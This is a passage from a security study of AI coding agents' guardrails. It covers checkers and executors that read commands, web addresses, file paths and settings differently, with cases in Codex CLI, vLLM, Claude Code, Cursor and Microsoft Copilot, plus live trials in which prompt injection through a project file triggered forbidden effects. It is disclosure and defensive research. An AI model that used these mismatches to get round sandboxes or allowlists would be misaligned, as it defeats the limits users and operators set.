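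Li attributes Qwen Code's high rates on the advisory inputs and the attack templates to this fault. A better parser would not help, because the parser had found the inner command and the product discarded the warning. The fix is to change the precedence so that a user's approval of one command doesn't cancel a check on a different command inside it. Docker's ordering of deny, allow and ask rules has a similar effect, but Docker documents that order, so users can plan around it.

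### Codex CLI and the sandbox that approval switches off

Anthropic advises backing up a deny rule with a sandbox, but this works only if the sandbox stays on. Li tested Codex CLI's own operating-system sandbox both alone and together with approval rules. In read-only mode, the sandbox alone prevented every lasting file change the monitors could detect across all 33 advisory inputs, 55 utility cases and 28 project-file cases. These runs counted only file changes, so unwanted programs may still have started.

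Li then added allow rules for the inspection programs in the read-only policy. When every command in a line matches an allow rule, Codex runs the line without a sandbox, even if the user has selected read-only mode. Allow rules matched in 39 of the 55 utility cases, 7 of the 33 advisory inputs and 15 of the 28 project-file cases.

The figure of 39 is partly inferred. Li counted the cases in which the checker returned "allow" and relied on the finding that this answer skips the sandbox. Ten live runs, five with each of two language models, provide direct confirmation. In all ten, the forbidden effect occurred and the sandbox process never started. In some, a permitted program launched another that the user's rules expressly forbade.

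Li classifies the behaviour as a defect, but OpenAI documents much of it as a feature. OpenAI's *Rules* defines "allow" as running a command outside the sandbox without a prompt, and introduces the rule system as a way to control what runs outside the sandbox. Another documentation page recommends rules when a workflow needs a specific exception.

This design lets allowed commands do work that the sandbox would otherwise block. In May 2026 OpenAI described its internal rules, which let agents view proposed code changes on GitHub and inspect running servers. These commands need network access, which the sandbox blocks by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If an allow rule only removed the prompt, the commands would start without delay and then fail. In the usual preset, Codex already runs commands in the project folder without asking, so a rule is needed mainly for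 a command that has to leave the sandbox.

"Allow" has a narrower meaning in Claude Code, where an allow rule removes a prompt but doesn't affect the sandbox. A developer who expects the same of Codex might write allow rules for a few harmless-looking inspection programs and end up running all of them outside the sandbox. OpenAI's page on rules doesn't mention read-only mode. Li's classification seems fair for users in that mode, because a rule about program names has overridden the limit they set on what commands can do. But the rule works as intended if the user wrote it to let a command run outside the sandbox.

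Codex also has a mode that lets the agent write to the project. In this mode, the sandbox protected Git's records in all eight cases that targeted them and permitted all 20 ordinary project writes, as OpenAI intends. Codex's classifier of dangerous commands added little protection, rating 27 of the 28 project-file cases as safe to run without confirmation, including the deletion of whole folders.

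Li also found a problem that no approval check could catch, because the action never reached a checker. When Codex started in an untrusted project, it could run a program specified by that project, outside the sandbox and before the model had proposed any command.

### What stricter checking costs

Li also measured over-blocking, using the everyday commands in the two right-hand columns of the table. Of these, 161 only read, so a good checker should let them run. The other 316 do more than read, so a checker with a read-only policy should stop them or ask.

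Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI over-allowed only 2 of the 316, but escalated 28 (17 percent) and 37 (23 percent) of the harmless commands, respectively. Roo Code, Qwen Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode escalated less than 4 percent of the harmless commands and over-allowed between 12 and 53 of the 316. Cline's figures aren't comparable, since its normal mode has no allowlist and Li had to use its standard check instead of the common policy.

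OpenAI's documentation helps explain Codex's position. Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words joined by basic operators. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex treats the whole line as a single command, which is unlikely to match any allow rule. This avoids most parsing errors but produces many needless approval prompts.

The trade-off doesn't always hold, though. Continue did worse than Roo Code in both right-hand columns, although it was far stricter on the attack suites. How often it escalates ordinary commands also depends heavily on which ones are tested. Li replayed 1,457 shell calls from 60 recorded sessions of agents working on real software projects. Continue escalated 384 of the 564 read-only calls, or 68 percent, compared with 11 percent on the everyday set.

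The recorded sessions are also the best available indication of how often checkers err when nobody is attacking. Codex CLI, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each allowed about 350 of the calls, and nine of those had an effect that the read-only policy forbids. In five, Git updated its own index file. In the other four, a text-processing program on the allowlist edited files, an example of the utility problem in ordinary work. Li notes that an explicit rule against that form of editing would have stopped all four.

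OpenCode over-allowed 74 of 542 calls, mostly because it didn't check redirections that write text to a file. The edits weren't necessarily harmful, since the agents in the sessions were supposed to change files. The calls count as errors only because Li judged them by a read-only policy.

### Live trials with two models

A checker might fail when tested alone while another part of the product still prevents the effect. Li therefore ran all eight complete products with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and monitored what happened on the machine. With each model, 33 trials used restrictions that Li had configured, and 13 used modes that permit the action by default.

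Under the configured rules, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek's model. In the permissive modes, it occurred in 13 of 13 and 10 of 13. All 16 product-model pairings produced at least one forbidden effect. Continue's two pairings did so only in the product's default mode for unattended use, which allows shell commands, so those results reflect that setting rather than a broken rule.

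Most of the gap between 32 and 24 comes from the models. In six of the nine trials where DeepSeek's model caused no forbidden effect under configured rules, it never issued a shell command. In two more, it wrapped the test command in another command, and Mistral Vibe asked for approval. Only Qwen Code stopped a test command that a model had passed on unchanged. It did so once with each model, because a separate check recognised the command as a file edit.

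Li paired these trials with 28 controls per model: ten harmless commands that should run and 18 forbidden actions that the product should block. Li counted a block only if the product had logged a rejection, and all 56 controls came out as expected. They rule out the simplest explanation for the failures, that the guardrail was off or a rule was misspelled. The same products rejected plainly forbidden commands but let through others that had a forbidden effect.

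Li's prompts asked the models directly to run the test commands, to find out whether the product would stop them. An attacker usually has to rely on prompt injection, so even with the controls, 32 of 33 is not an attacker's success rate. In a smaller set of trials, Li placed the instruction in a project's introductory file. OpenCode then produced the effect in 4 of 4 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 2 of 4 with DeepSeek's model. Roo Code produced it in 5 of 5 and 1 of 5, respectively. With so few trials, these figures show only that injection through a project file works and that the choice of model matters.

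### How far the figures reach, and what vendors have fixed

The results are for specific versions from November 2026, running on Linux with Bash 5.2. Other shells split some lines differently, so the parsing results may not apply to them. Li excluded closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, and the eight agents do not include Claude Code or Cursor.

The attack rates also depend on how Li composed the suites. Automatic variations make up almost two thirds of the 4,174 active inputs, and Li didn't remove duplicates between suites. An average over all inputs would mainly reflect the program that generated the variations, so the separate suites are more informative. Codex's checker allowed 39 of the 55 cases (71 percent) that Li selected from program manuals, but this rate doesn't measure how often inspection commands change a file in ordinary use.

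The study is lenient in that it doesn't score agents for reading files outside the project, so a checker that lets an agent open a file of passwords isn't penalized. The finding that all eight products have a utility problem doesn't depend on any of these choices, since one working case is enough to establish it for a given version.

Li reported the defects privately on 22 November 2026 to OpenAI, Google, Mistral, the maintainers of tree-sitter-bash, and the developers of Qwen Code, OpenCode and Cline. Li is withholding the exact inputs for unpatched defects until the 90-day disclosure period ends on 20 February 2027. Roo Code and Continue received only courtesy notices because their developers had already archived both projects, so their defects will probably remain.

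OpenAI released Codex CLI 0.172.0 two days after the disclosure. A Japanese summary of the release, oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026), lists the main changes, including one that restores a session's saved sandbox permissions when the user resumes it. None of these changes what an allow rule does to the sandbox. Two days was little time for a repair, and OpenAI may not think a documented exception needs one. A clearer warning in read-only mode would address much of the danger without breaking the workflows that rely on the exception.

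## Web addresses, file paths and pattern matching

Besides running shell commands, agents fetch web pages, download images and open files. Rules for these actions usually limit which websites an agent may contact or which folder it may read files from. Web addresses and file paths are much simpler than Bash, and published standards define how to write them. Checkers still misread them, often because they compare them as plain text while the executor parses them into parts.

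### How a host allowlist works

In the address `https://images.example.com/cats/tabby.png`, `https` is the scheme, which names the protocol. The host, `images.example.com`, is the machine to contact, and the path, `/cats/tabby.png`, identifies what that machine should send. An address can also contain a user name before the host, though people rarely use this now.

A host allowlist names the hosts that a program may contact. The checker parses the address to extract the host and looks for it in the list. If the host is there, an HTTP client, the program that makes web requests, connects to it and fetches the content. If the client receives the original address, it parses that address again to find the host.

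Let A be the allowlist, v(u) the host that the checker extracts from an address u, and x(u) the host that the client contacts. The checker allows u when v(u) is in A, so the agreement condition becomes

v(u) ∈ A ⇒ x(u) ∈ A, for every address u

The two parsers may still disagree about addresses that the checker refuses.

A checker can go wrong even in extracting the host from a web address. Browser Use, a tool that lets a language model operate a web browser, has a setting for allowed domains. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), versions before 0.1.45 mishandled addresses with user information before the host.

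Host allowlists also protect the servers that run language models. Many models accept images, audio and video, and their servers often let users supply an address instead of a file. The server then requests that address from inside the operator's network. If the address leads to an internal machine, the user has reached a machine they couldn't contact directly. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

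vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers. Its documentation, vLLM's *Security*, recommends that operators list the domains from which the server may download media. Without such a list, a malicious user could direct the server to internal services, or to files large enough to exhaust its memory.

### Three parsers in vLLM

vLLM's MediaConnector component, which downloads the media, was the subject of a request-forgery advisory in October 2025, OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025). A second advisory, published on 27 January 2026, described a way to bypass the domain allowlist. MITRE's *vLLM vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in `MediaConnector`* (2026) is the official record.

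vLLM's checker extracted the host from the address with a parser from urllib, part of Python's standard library. If the host was on the allowed list, vLLM passed the original address to Requests, an HTTP client that uses a parser from a different library, urllib3. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026), the two parsers follow different standards and treat a backslash differently.

One of those standards, the IETF's RFC 3986, doesn't permit a backslash in an address, so a parser has to either reject the address or choose its own way to handle it. The other, from a group of browser makers called WHATWG, has programs treat a backslash in an ordinary web address as a forward slash. A forward slash ends the host, so two parsers can find different hosts in the same string. Each library's behaviour was defensible on its own, and the fault came from using one to check the address and the other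 to connect.

As a result, a user could make the server send requests to internal machines despite the allowlist. MITRE gives the example of llm-d, a system for running vLLM across many machines, where a forged request to a management address could report false figures about a server's state and destabilize the whole system. vLLM's developers fixed the fault in version 0.14.1. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in several of its products, lists nine updates for it in the same record.

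The repair switched the checker to urllib3's parser to match Requests. But MediaConnector also has an asynchronous download method, which uses a different client, aiohttp, that relies on a third parser, yarl.

| Download method | Checker's parser | HTTP client | Client's parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the repair | urllib | Requests | urllib3 |
| Ordinary, after the repair | urllib3 | Requests | urllib3 |
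| Asynchronous, after the repair | urllib3 | aiohttp | yarl |

urllib3 and yarl also treat backslashes differently, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) describes, so the asynchronous method could still contact a host that wasn't on the list. OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) made this second fault public on 9 March, and version 0.17.0 fixed it. The records don't agree on every detail. The January advisory dates the first repair to version 0.14.1 and the March one to 0.15.1, and the two entries for the second fault rate its severity at 5.4 and 7.1 out of 10.

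With several clients x₁, x₂, …, xₙ behind one check, the condition has to hold for each of them:

v(u) ∈ A ⇒ xᵢ(u) ∈ A, for every address u and every client i

The first repair worked for Requests but not for aiohttp. A developer who tested it only through the ordinary method would have seen it work. The first advisory had named both methods, so the information needed to find the second fault was available in January. A repair to this kind of check has to start with a list of every component that acts on its result.

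Two later faults in vLLM show how hard it is to keep that list complete. OSV's *GHSA-pf3h-qjgv-vcpr* (April 2026) concerns the batch runner, which processes a file of requests. The runner's download function parsed an address only to find the scheme, then fetched it without checking the host. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34753* gives the affected versions as 0.16.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0. The batch runner now uses the same allowlist as the rest of vLLM.

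In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) reported that the code supporting one model fetched images and audio itself, bypassing MediaConnector's protections. The code could also read local files. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

In the terms that Toyoda and colleagues use for agents, these downloads bypassed the check, so a better parser would not have prevented either fault. The April advisory does show that MediaConnector's ordinary method now gives the client the address as rewritten by the checker's parser, which is a step towards using one parser throughout. Red Hat's advice to separate vLLM servers from the rest of the internal network is probably more useful for routes that nobody has thought of, because a network barrier works whichever library makes the request.

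### Requests that follow the first one

A website can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to fetch a different address. HTTP clients often follow redirects automatically. If the checker examined only the first address, the client may reach a host that isn't on the list, even if both parsers read that first address the same way. vLLM suggests that operators who restrict domains should consider turning redirects off. This also blocks some legitimate requests, because ordinary websites use redirects when they move a file.

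A network sandbox can cover redirects too, since it checks each connection a program tries to make, but it must interpret host names correctly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the filter in Claude Code's network sandbox and the operating system could interpret the same host name differently, a fault Anthropic says it fixed in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that an agent inside Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in isolation, could cause an approved server to contact an unapproved one, and that Vercel had no patch yet.

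How well a host allowlist works depends on what the operator wants it to prevent. vLLM's sample list includes `github.com`, where anyone can publish a file. Including it is reasonable if the aim is to keep the server away from internal machines. It would be riskier for an agent that handles confidential data, because an agent with a GitHub account can upload as well as download.

### Prefix matching

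Some checkers extract the correct host but compare it incorrectly. Host names run from specific to general, and whoever owns the right-hand end controls everything to its left. The owner of `example.com` can create `docs.example.com`, `images.example.com` and any other name ending in `.example.com`.

A checker that trusts `docs.example.com` and accepts any host beginning with those characters will also accept `docs.example.com.example.net`, which belongs to the owner of `example.net`. The check fails because it matches the start of the hostname, while ownership is determined by the domain at the end.

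Comparing the ends of hostnames is better but can still accept the wrong host, since `notexample.com` ends with `example.com` and may belong to someone else. A correct test accepts a host that equals the trusted name or, if the rule also covers subdomains, ends with a dot followed by that name. vLLM's check requires equality, so if an operator lists only `example.com`, it refuses users' pictures from `images.example.com`.

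Claude Code had a prefix test of this sort. Its web-fetching tool could contact certain trusted domains, such as Python's documentation site, without asking the user. NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, published on 3 February 2026, records that the tool recognised them with `startsWith()`, which compares only the beginning of a string. An attacker could therefore register a domain that passed the test, and Claude Code might send data there without the user's consent. Version 1.0.111 fixed the test. Praetorian, the security firm whose researcher found the fault, reports that Anthropic acknowledged it within a day.

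The same researcher then found that Anthropic's software had contained this error before, in a folder check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. One of its reference programs, the filesystem server, gives a model access to folders the user has chosen. If the user allows `/home/ana/report`, a prefix test also accepts `/home/ana/report-old`, a different folder whose name starts the same way. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) made the fault public on 2 July 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) credits Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate with finding it and lists 2025.7.1 as the fixed version.

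A month later, MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025) described the same mistake in Claude Code's limit on which folders it could access. An attack required a second folder whose name began with the project folder's name and a way to put untrusted text in the model's context. Version 0.2.111 fixed the flaw.

The same comparison error appeared three times in Anthropic's software, twice for folders and once for domains. Nothing in the records suggests that Anthropic is unusual in this. A prefix test is the obvious way to write the comparison, and it gives the right answer for every input an honest user is likely to try.

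Such repetition is hard to notice in public catalogues, which list Claude Code's domain fault under "open redirect", the two folder faults under "path traversal", and the vLLM faults under request forgery. A search for "interpretation conflict", the label on Roo Code's comment fault, would find none of them, so a count of mismatches based on catalogue labels will probably be too low.

The records are also poor evidence about attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted on the first vLLM record that a demonstration of the exploit existed, and on the record of Claude Code's folder fault that it knew of no exploitation. It added both notes within about a day of publication, too early to learn much about what attackers did later.

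### Patterns and anchors

Unlike a plain list, a regular expression leaves open whether it must match all of the text or only part of it. Many programs accept a match anywhere in the text, so an author who wants the pattern to cover all of it has to add the anchors `^` for the start and `$` for the end.

Suppose a company lets only employee number 4711 approve invoices. The pattern `4711` also matches 94711 and 47110, because both contain those four digits in that order. The anchored pattern `^4711$` matches only the intended number. But in `^4711|5822$`, where the upright bar means "or", the first anchor applies only to 4711 and the second only to 5822, so 47110 still passes. Adding brackets, as in `^(4711|5822)$`, applies both anchors to both numbers.

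MITRE notes that an allowlist pattern without anchors may let through malicious data before or after the matching part. In a denylist, the same omission makes the rule match more than its author intended, so it tends to block too much.

A fault at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, closely resembles the invoice example, though it was in general software, not an AI product. Four of AWS's open-source projects used filters meant to let only approved GitHub accounts start certain automatic builds. The filters checked account numbers but had no anchors, so a longer number that contained an approved one also passed. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that this could have given an outsider administrative permissions over the projects. The security firm Wiz reported the fault on 25 August 2025, and AWS anchored the filters two days later, according to Wiz's *CodeBreach*.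 AWS found no sign that anyone else had used the fault.

AWS attributes the fault to those projects' settings, not to CodeBuild, the service that ran the filters. That is fair, since CodeBuild applied each pattern as written. But the people who wrote the filters clearly wanted a list of accounts, and a field that accepted plain account numbers would have given them one.

In Jupyter Server, which runs the notebooks that many data scientists and AI researchers work in, the error was in the program rather than in the pattern. An administrator can supply a pattern for the websites that may send requests to the server. The program checked sites against this pattern using Python's `re.match()`, which ties a pattern to the start of the text but not to the end. According to GCVE's *Regular Expression without Anchors*, a site whose name began with a trusted name therefore passed too. The developers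 fixed this in version 2.18.0, in May 2026. That one change corrected how the program read every administrator's pattern, whereas AWS had to correct its filters and then audit its other projects for the same mistake.

### Where a path leads

The operating system follows a file path from left to right, and the text alone doesn't always show where the path leads. Unlike a domain name, a path doesn't identify an owner at its right-hand end.

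The segment `..` means "go up one folder". The path `/home/ana/project/../letters/june.txt` begins inside `project` but leads to `/home/ana/letters/june.txt`. Programs produce paths like this in ordinary work, so a checker has to work out where each one leads, because refusing them all would block legitimate ones.

Symbolic links are harder to check. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere, but it looks like any other name in a path, and only the file system records where it points. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes a second fault in the MCP filesystem server, in which links inside an allowed folder could give access to files outside it. The July 2025 release fixed both this and the prefix fault.

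Symbolic links can also cause a checker and the operating system to resolve a path containing `..` to different files. Suppose `/project/shared` is a symbolic link to `/data/team`. A checker that simplifies `/project/shared/../notes.txt` as text removes `shared` and `..` and gets `/project/notes.txt`. Linux follows the link first, goes up one folder from `/data/team`, and opens `/data/notes.txt`.

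The remedy is to convert the path to canonical form before comparing it. The checker asks the operating system to follow the links and the relative segments in order, and receives one absolute path. If canon(p) is that path and d is the canonical path of an allowed folder, the test is

canon(p) = d, or canon(p) begins with d followed by "/"

The final slash prevents confusion between `report` and `report-old`. Links are part of the state σ, so a link that changes between the check and the opening of the file can still cause a mismatch. A sandbox has an advantage here because the kernel applies the sandbox's limits as it opens the file, after following the links.

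Letter case can also cause a mismatch. Windows and macOS normally treat `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` as the same file, while Linux treats them as two. Cursor protects some sensitive files from its agent, including one that configures its MCP tools. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (3 October 2025) reports that this protection was case-sensitive even on file systems that aren't. A prompt injection could therefore get the agent to change a protected file by using different letter case in its name, and through that file run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

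OpenClaw had the opposite flaw. Its command allowlist can contain patterns for the paths of permitted programs. *Permissive Regular Expression*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes two errors in how OpenClaw matched these patterns. OpenClaw converted them to lower case, although Linux treats upper and lower case as different. Unlike a shell, it also let `?`, the wildcard for any single character, match the slash between folders. A pattern meant for programs in one folder could therefore match a program in another. The developers fixed both errors in version 2026.3.11.

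Cursor matched files against a protected list too strictly, and OpenClaw matched programs against a permitted list too loosely, so both allowed things they should have refused. One computer can have both case-sensitive and case-insensitive disks, so no single rule about letter case is right everywhere. A checker that can't tell which kind of disk it is dealing with should ignore case when it matches forbidden paths and respect case when it matches permitted ones. On some disks this will block files unnecessarily, but it won't let through any that should be blocked.

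## Settings and schemas that the code reads differently

The faults in this section occur when a program reads its input correctly but interprets a setting, policy or schema differently than its author intended. For example, a checker can extract the right host from a web address but misinterpret the list of permitted hosts, and so allow a request that the operator meant to forbid.

### An empty list of allowed domains

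Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox on sandbox-runtime, an open-source library whose `allowedDomains` setting lists the hosts that sandboxed programs may contact. According to the documentation, an empty list meant no network access, but before version 0.0.16 it left the whole network open. The official advisory for this fault (CVE-2025-66479), reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), attributes it to a bug in the sandboxing logic.

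Guan's *allowedDomains*, a post by a security researcher who reported the fault, shows the code. If the settings contained no list, the code substituted an empty one. It then turned on the network restrictions only if the list had any entries.

| Setting | Expected behaviour | Behaviour before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No list (undefined) | Allow every host | Allow every host |
| Empty list | Block every host | Allow every host |
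| List containing `example.com` | Allow only `example.com` | Allow only `example.com` |

For a list A that the user has supplied and a host h, the documented rule and the rule in the code were

documented: allow h ⇔ h ∈ A

code: allow h ⇔ h ∈ A or |A| = 0

The two rules agree for every list with at least one entry, so a developer who tested the setting with a sample domain would have seen it work. Because the first step replaced a missing list with an empty one, the second step could not use the list itself to distinguish "no restrictions" from "no network".

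The old code used one test to decide both whether to restrict the network and whether to start the filtering proxy. The repaired library restricts the network if the settings contain any network configuration, and starts the proxy only if there are domains to filter. If the list of domains is empty, the restrictions apply and no proxy runs, so a sandboxed program can't reach anything on the network.

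A GitHub user, bendrucker, reported the problem on 18 November 2025, and Guan reported it separately three days later. Anthropic patched the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. Guan credits Anthropic with a quick fix but criticises how it told users. In the Claude Code release notes, Anthropic mentioned a fix to the proxy's name resolution but did not mention security, and the CVE record lists only the library. When Guan asked for a separate record for Claude Code, Anthropic replied that the root cause was in the library. Guan later told SecurityWeek that teams with the affected setting had no way to know their sandbox was effectively off and were not notified afterwards.

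Anthropic was right about where the fault lay. But people search these records to find out whether the product they use is affected, and many Claude Code users have probably never heard of sandbox-runtime. Listing both Claude Code and sandbox-runtime in the record would have taken little effort.

The severity scores range from 1.8 to 10 out of 10. The official score is 1.8, or "low", under version 4 of CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives 2.3 under version 3.1, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists the 1.8 beside a version 3 score of 10, or "critical". The low scores are based on an attacker who already has local access and high privileges. The score of 10 is based on a remote attacker with no privileges, but it counts no loss of confidential data, although leaking data is the most obvious use of an open network. Neither set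 of assumptions fits an agent, because an outsider can influence it through a web page without an account on the machine.

The effect of an empty allowlist in Claude Code now depends on the mode and other settings. Anthropic now documents that the list starts empty and that the program prompts the user about each new host in ordinary interactive use. It refuses new hosts without prompting if a strict-allowlist setting is on, and admits them in the mode that skips permission prompts unless a stricter setting blocks them. Permission rules for Claude Code's web-fetching tool can also add domains to the allowlist. These behaviours match the documentation, so they don't breach the agreement condition, but an administrator who wants no network access must do more than leave the list empty.

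### Which tools a rule covers

In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file applies to a tool and a path, such as `Read(./secrets/**)`, so another tool may still reach the same file. The sandbox, which is off by default, has a separate setting, `denyRead`, with a different scope. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code also adds the paths in `Read` deny rules to the sandbox's limits, which extends what those rules cover. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation.

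| Way of reaching the file | `Read` deny rule, sandbox off | `Read` deny rule, sandbox on | `denyRead` alone, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in reading tool | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| A familiar shell command that names the file | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| A script that opens the file itself | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| A local MCP server | Not among the listed uses | Not among the listed uses | Does not apply |

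A `Read` deny rule doesn't stop scripts from opening the file if the sandbox is off, and `denyRead` alone doesn't stop the built-in reading tool. Local MCP servers, in the last row, are the most difficult case because they run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. theorydelta, an anonymous guide and so a weak source, reports that these servers can read files covered by a deny rule, which is consistent with Anthropic's description. To put every route behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or sandbox-runtime.

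jankovd, in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, describes the consequences for one project. The developer had written deny rules for the folders that held passwords and keys, but the secrets still appeared in Claude Code's output. The rules applied to the reading tool, and the agent had obtained the text another way.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* records a related fault that Anthropic repaired. Before version 2.1.7, a deny rule on a file might not hold if Claude Code reached the file through a symbolic link. The rule covered the file's usual name but not the link's. Claude Code now checks both the requested path p and the path r that it resolves to. With D for the denied paths and A for the allowed ones, the tests are

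a deny rule applies if p ∈ D or r ∈ D

an allow rule applies only if p ∈ A and r ∈ A

Claude Code accepts some permission rules that have no effect. For example, the deny rule `Grep(docs/**)` appears to stop the search tool from searching the `docs` folder, but it never matches a search. The rule's author has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. Similarly, a `Write` rule that gives a path has no effect on writing, so the author needs an `Edit` rule.

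The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) describes an entire file that no component loaded. Many developer tools read an "ignore" file that lists what they should leave alone, and some users had written a `.claudeignore` file to protect their passwords. According to dev.ua, The Register put a file of test secrets in a folder, listed it in `.claudeignore`, and found that Claude Code still read it when asked. Anthropic now warns in its documentation that `.claudeignore` has no effect and tells users to move its entries into `Read` deny rules.

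### Which rule wins

Suppose an administrator denies access to the whole home folder but allows access to one project inside it. Under Claude Code's permission rules, the project is unreadable because a deny rule always wins. In the sandbox, the project is readable because, according to Anthropic, the rule with the narrower path wins. A deny entry for a folder inside the project would therefore still apply. The University of Vermont guide's explanation, that an allow entry overrides a deny entry, is too simple.

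Claude Code's sandbox settings and permission rules interpret a leading slash differently. In the sandbox settings, `/tmp/build` starts at the root of the disk. In a permission rule, a path with a single leading slash starts at a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings therefore protects a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own configuration folder, not the project's `secrets` folder.

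When several files set the same thing, Anthropic ranks the sources, with the organisation's managed settings at the top and the user's personal settings at the bottom. For a single value, the highest source wins. Most lists merge instead, so each file can add entries but can't remove another file's. Merging therefore makes a denylist stricter but an allowlist looser. The Vermont guide warns administrators that users can't undo a managed deny rule in the permission system, but can widen what the sandbox lets them read by adding entries of their own. Qwen Code's lost "ask" was also a precedence fault, although there the product's own rule order discarded a warning.

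Claude Code handles ambiguous network addresses well. Some addresses contain colons, and a colon can also introduce a port number, so an entry without brackets may have two readings. In a denylist, Claude Code blocks every reading it can parse. In an allowlist, it picks a reading that permits no more than the user wrote, or drops the entry. However, a denylist entry it can't parse at all blocks nothing.

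### Labelled emails in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a company's emails and documents. Companies can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to an item and set a data-loss-prevention policy to keep Copilot from processing items with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite such a policy. Microsoft's notice to administrators, quoted in Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, confirmed that Copilot was processing these emails incorrectly.

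A "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even though they had confidential labels, according to Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders appeared to be unaffected. Microsoft began deploying a fix within about a week, and some customers confirmed that it worked.

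The advisory therefore attributes the failure to Copilot's handling of the two folders. The labels were present and the companies had configured their policies. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that the company's access controls and data protection policies had stayed intact. That can be true of access controls, since users can already see their own sent messages and drafts. It is less convincing for data protection, because the policy was meant to keep labelled items away from Copilot and failed to do so in two folders. Microsoft's published explanation leaves open whether Copilot checked the items and got the wrong answer or never checked them.

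Office 365 IT Pros tested the policy after the fix arrived, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot Chat replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Confidential messages often end up in Sent Items, so according to the article, that folder would have been easy to test before release.

Even a working label may cover less than its name suggests. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a label that excludes content from Copilot in certain Office programs can leave it available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. An employee who receives a summary of a confidential document can't tell whether a program failed or the administrator relied on a label that didn't cover that program.

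### How a schema limits what a model can write

Programs often need a language model's output in a fixed form. JSON is a common text format for this, and a payment request in JSON might be `{"amount": 60, "currency": "EUR"}`. JSON Schema is a language for declaring which JSON documents are acceptable. A schema for this request could use the keywords `maximum` to cap the amount at 100 and `enum` to restrict the currency to EUR or USD.

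A validator reads a finished document and reports whether it satisfies the schema. Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is writing. An engine first compiles the schema into a set of constraints. A model writes one token at a time, and before each token the engine works out which choices could still lead to an acceptable document. It masks the others, so the model can't choose them. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a masked one, the model samples from

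q(t) = m(t) p(t) / Σᵤ m(u) p(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. After the model has written an amount of 60, an engine that enforces `maximum` masks all further digits, since 600 would exceed the cap. An engine that ignores `maximum` leaves them available, and the model can write 600 or 6,000. A validator given the same schema would reject both.

Let S be the set of documents that the schema permits and C the set that the compiled constraints permit. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, name the two ways in which these sets can differ:

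under-constrained: C contains a document that is not in S

over-constrained: S contains a document that is not in C

An under-constrained engine permits an over-allow, and over-constraining is a form of over-block. But an over-constrained engine pushes the model towards some other output instead of refusing or asking a person. If an engine wrongly dropped USD from the list of currencies, a model trying to request a payment in dollars would have to write another currency, such as EUR, and a validator would accept it.

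An engine that ignores a keyword usually allows more than the schema intends, because most keywords restrict something. Inside `not`, which forbids whatever the schema within it describes, ignoring a keyword usually makes the engine allow less. For example, a schema that forbids whole numbers up to 100 forbids every whole number if the engine ignores the upper limit.

Two components can disagree even when both follow the standard. The `format` keyword declares what kind of string a value should be, such as an email address or a date. Geng and colleagues note that validators ignore it by default under the current standard, so one program may accept any text in an email field while another, with format checks switched on, rejects anything that isn't an email address.

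### What JSONSchemaBench found

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas written for real use, including function signatures, settings for the Kubernetes server-management system and the Washington Post's content formats. They tested six engines, four open-source (Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar) and two closed (from OpenAI and Google's Gemini).

Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error, and empirical coverage is the share for which its output satisfies the schema. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how reliably an engine follows the schemas it accepts. For the open-source engines, a small Llama model generated one document per schema, and a standard validator with format checks enabled tested each document. An engine failed on a schema if it took more than 40 seconds to compile the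 schema or more than 40 seconds to generate the document.

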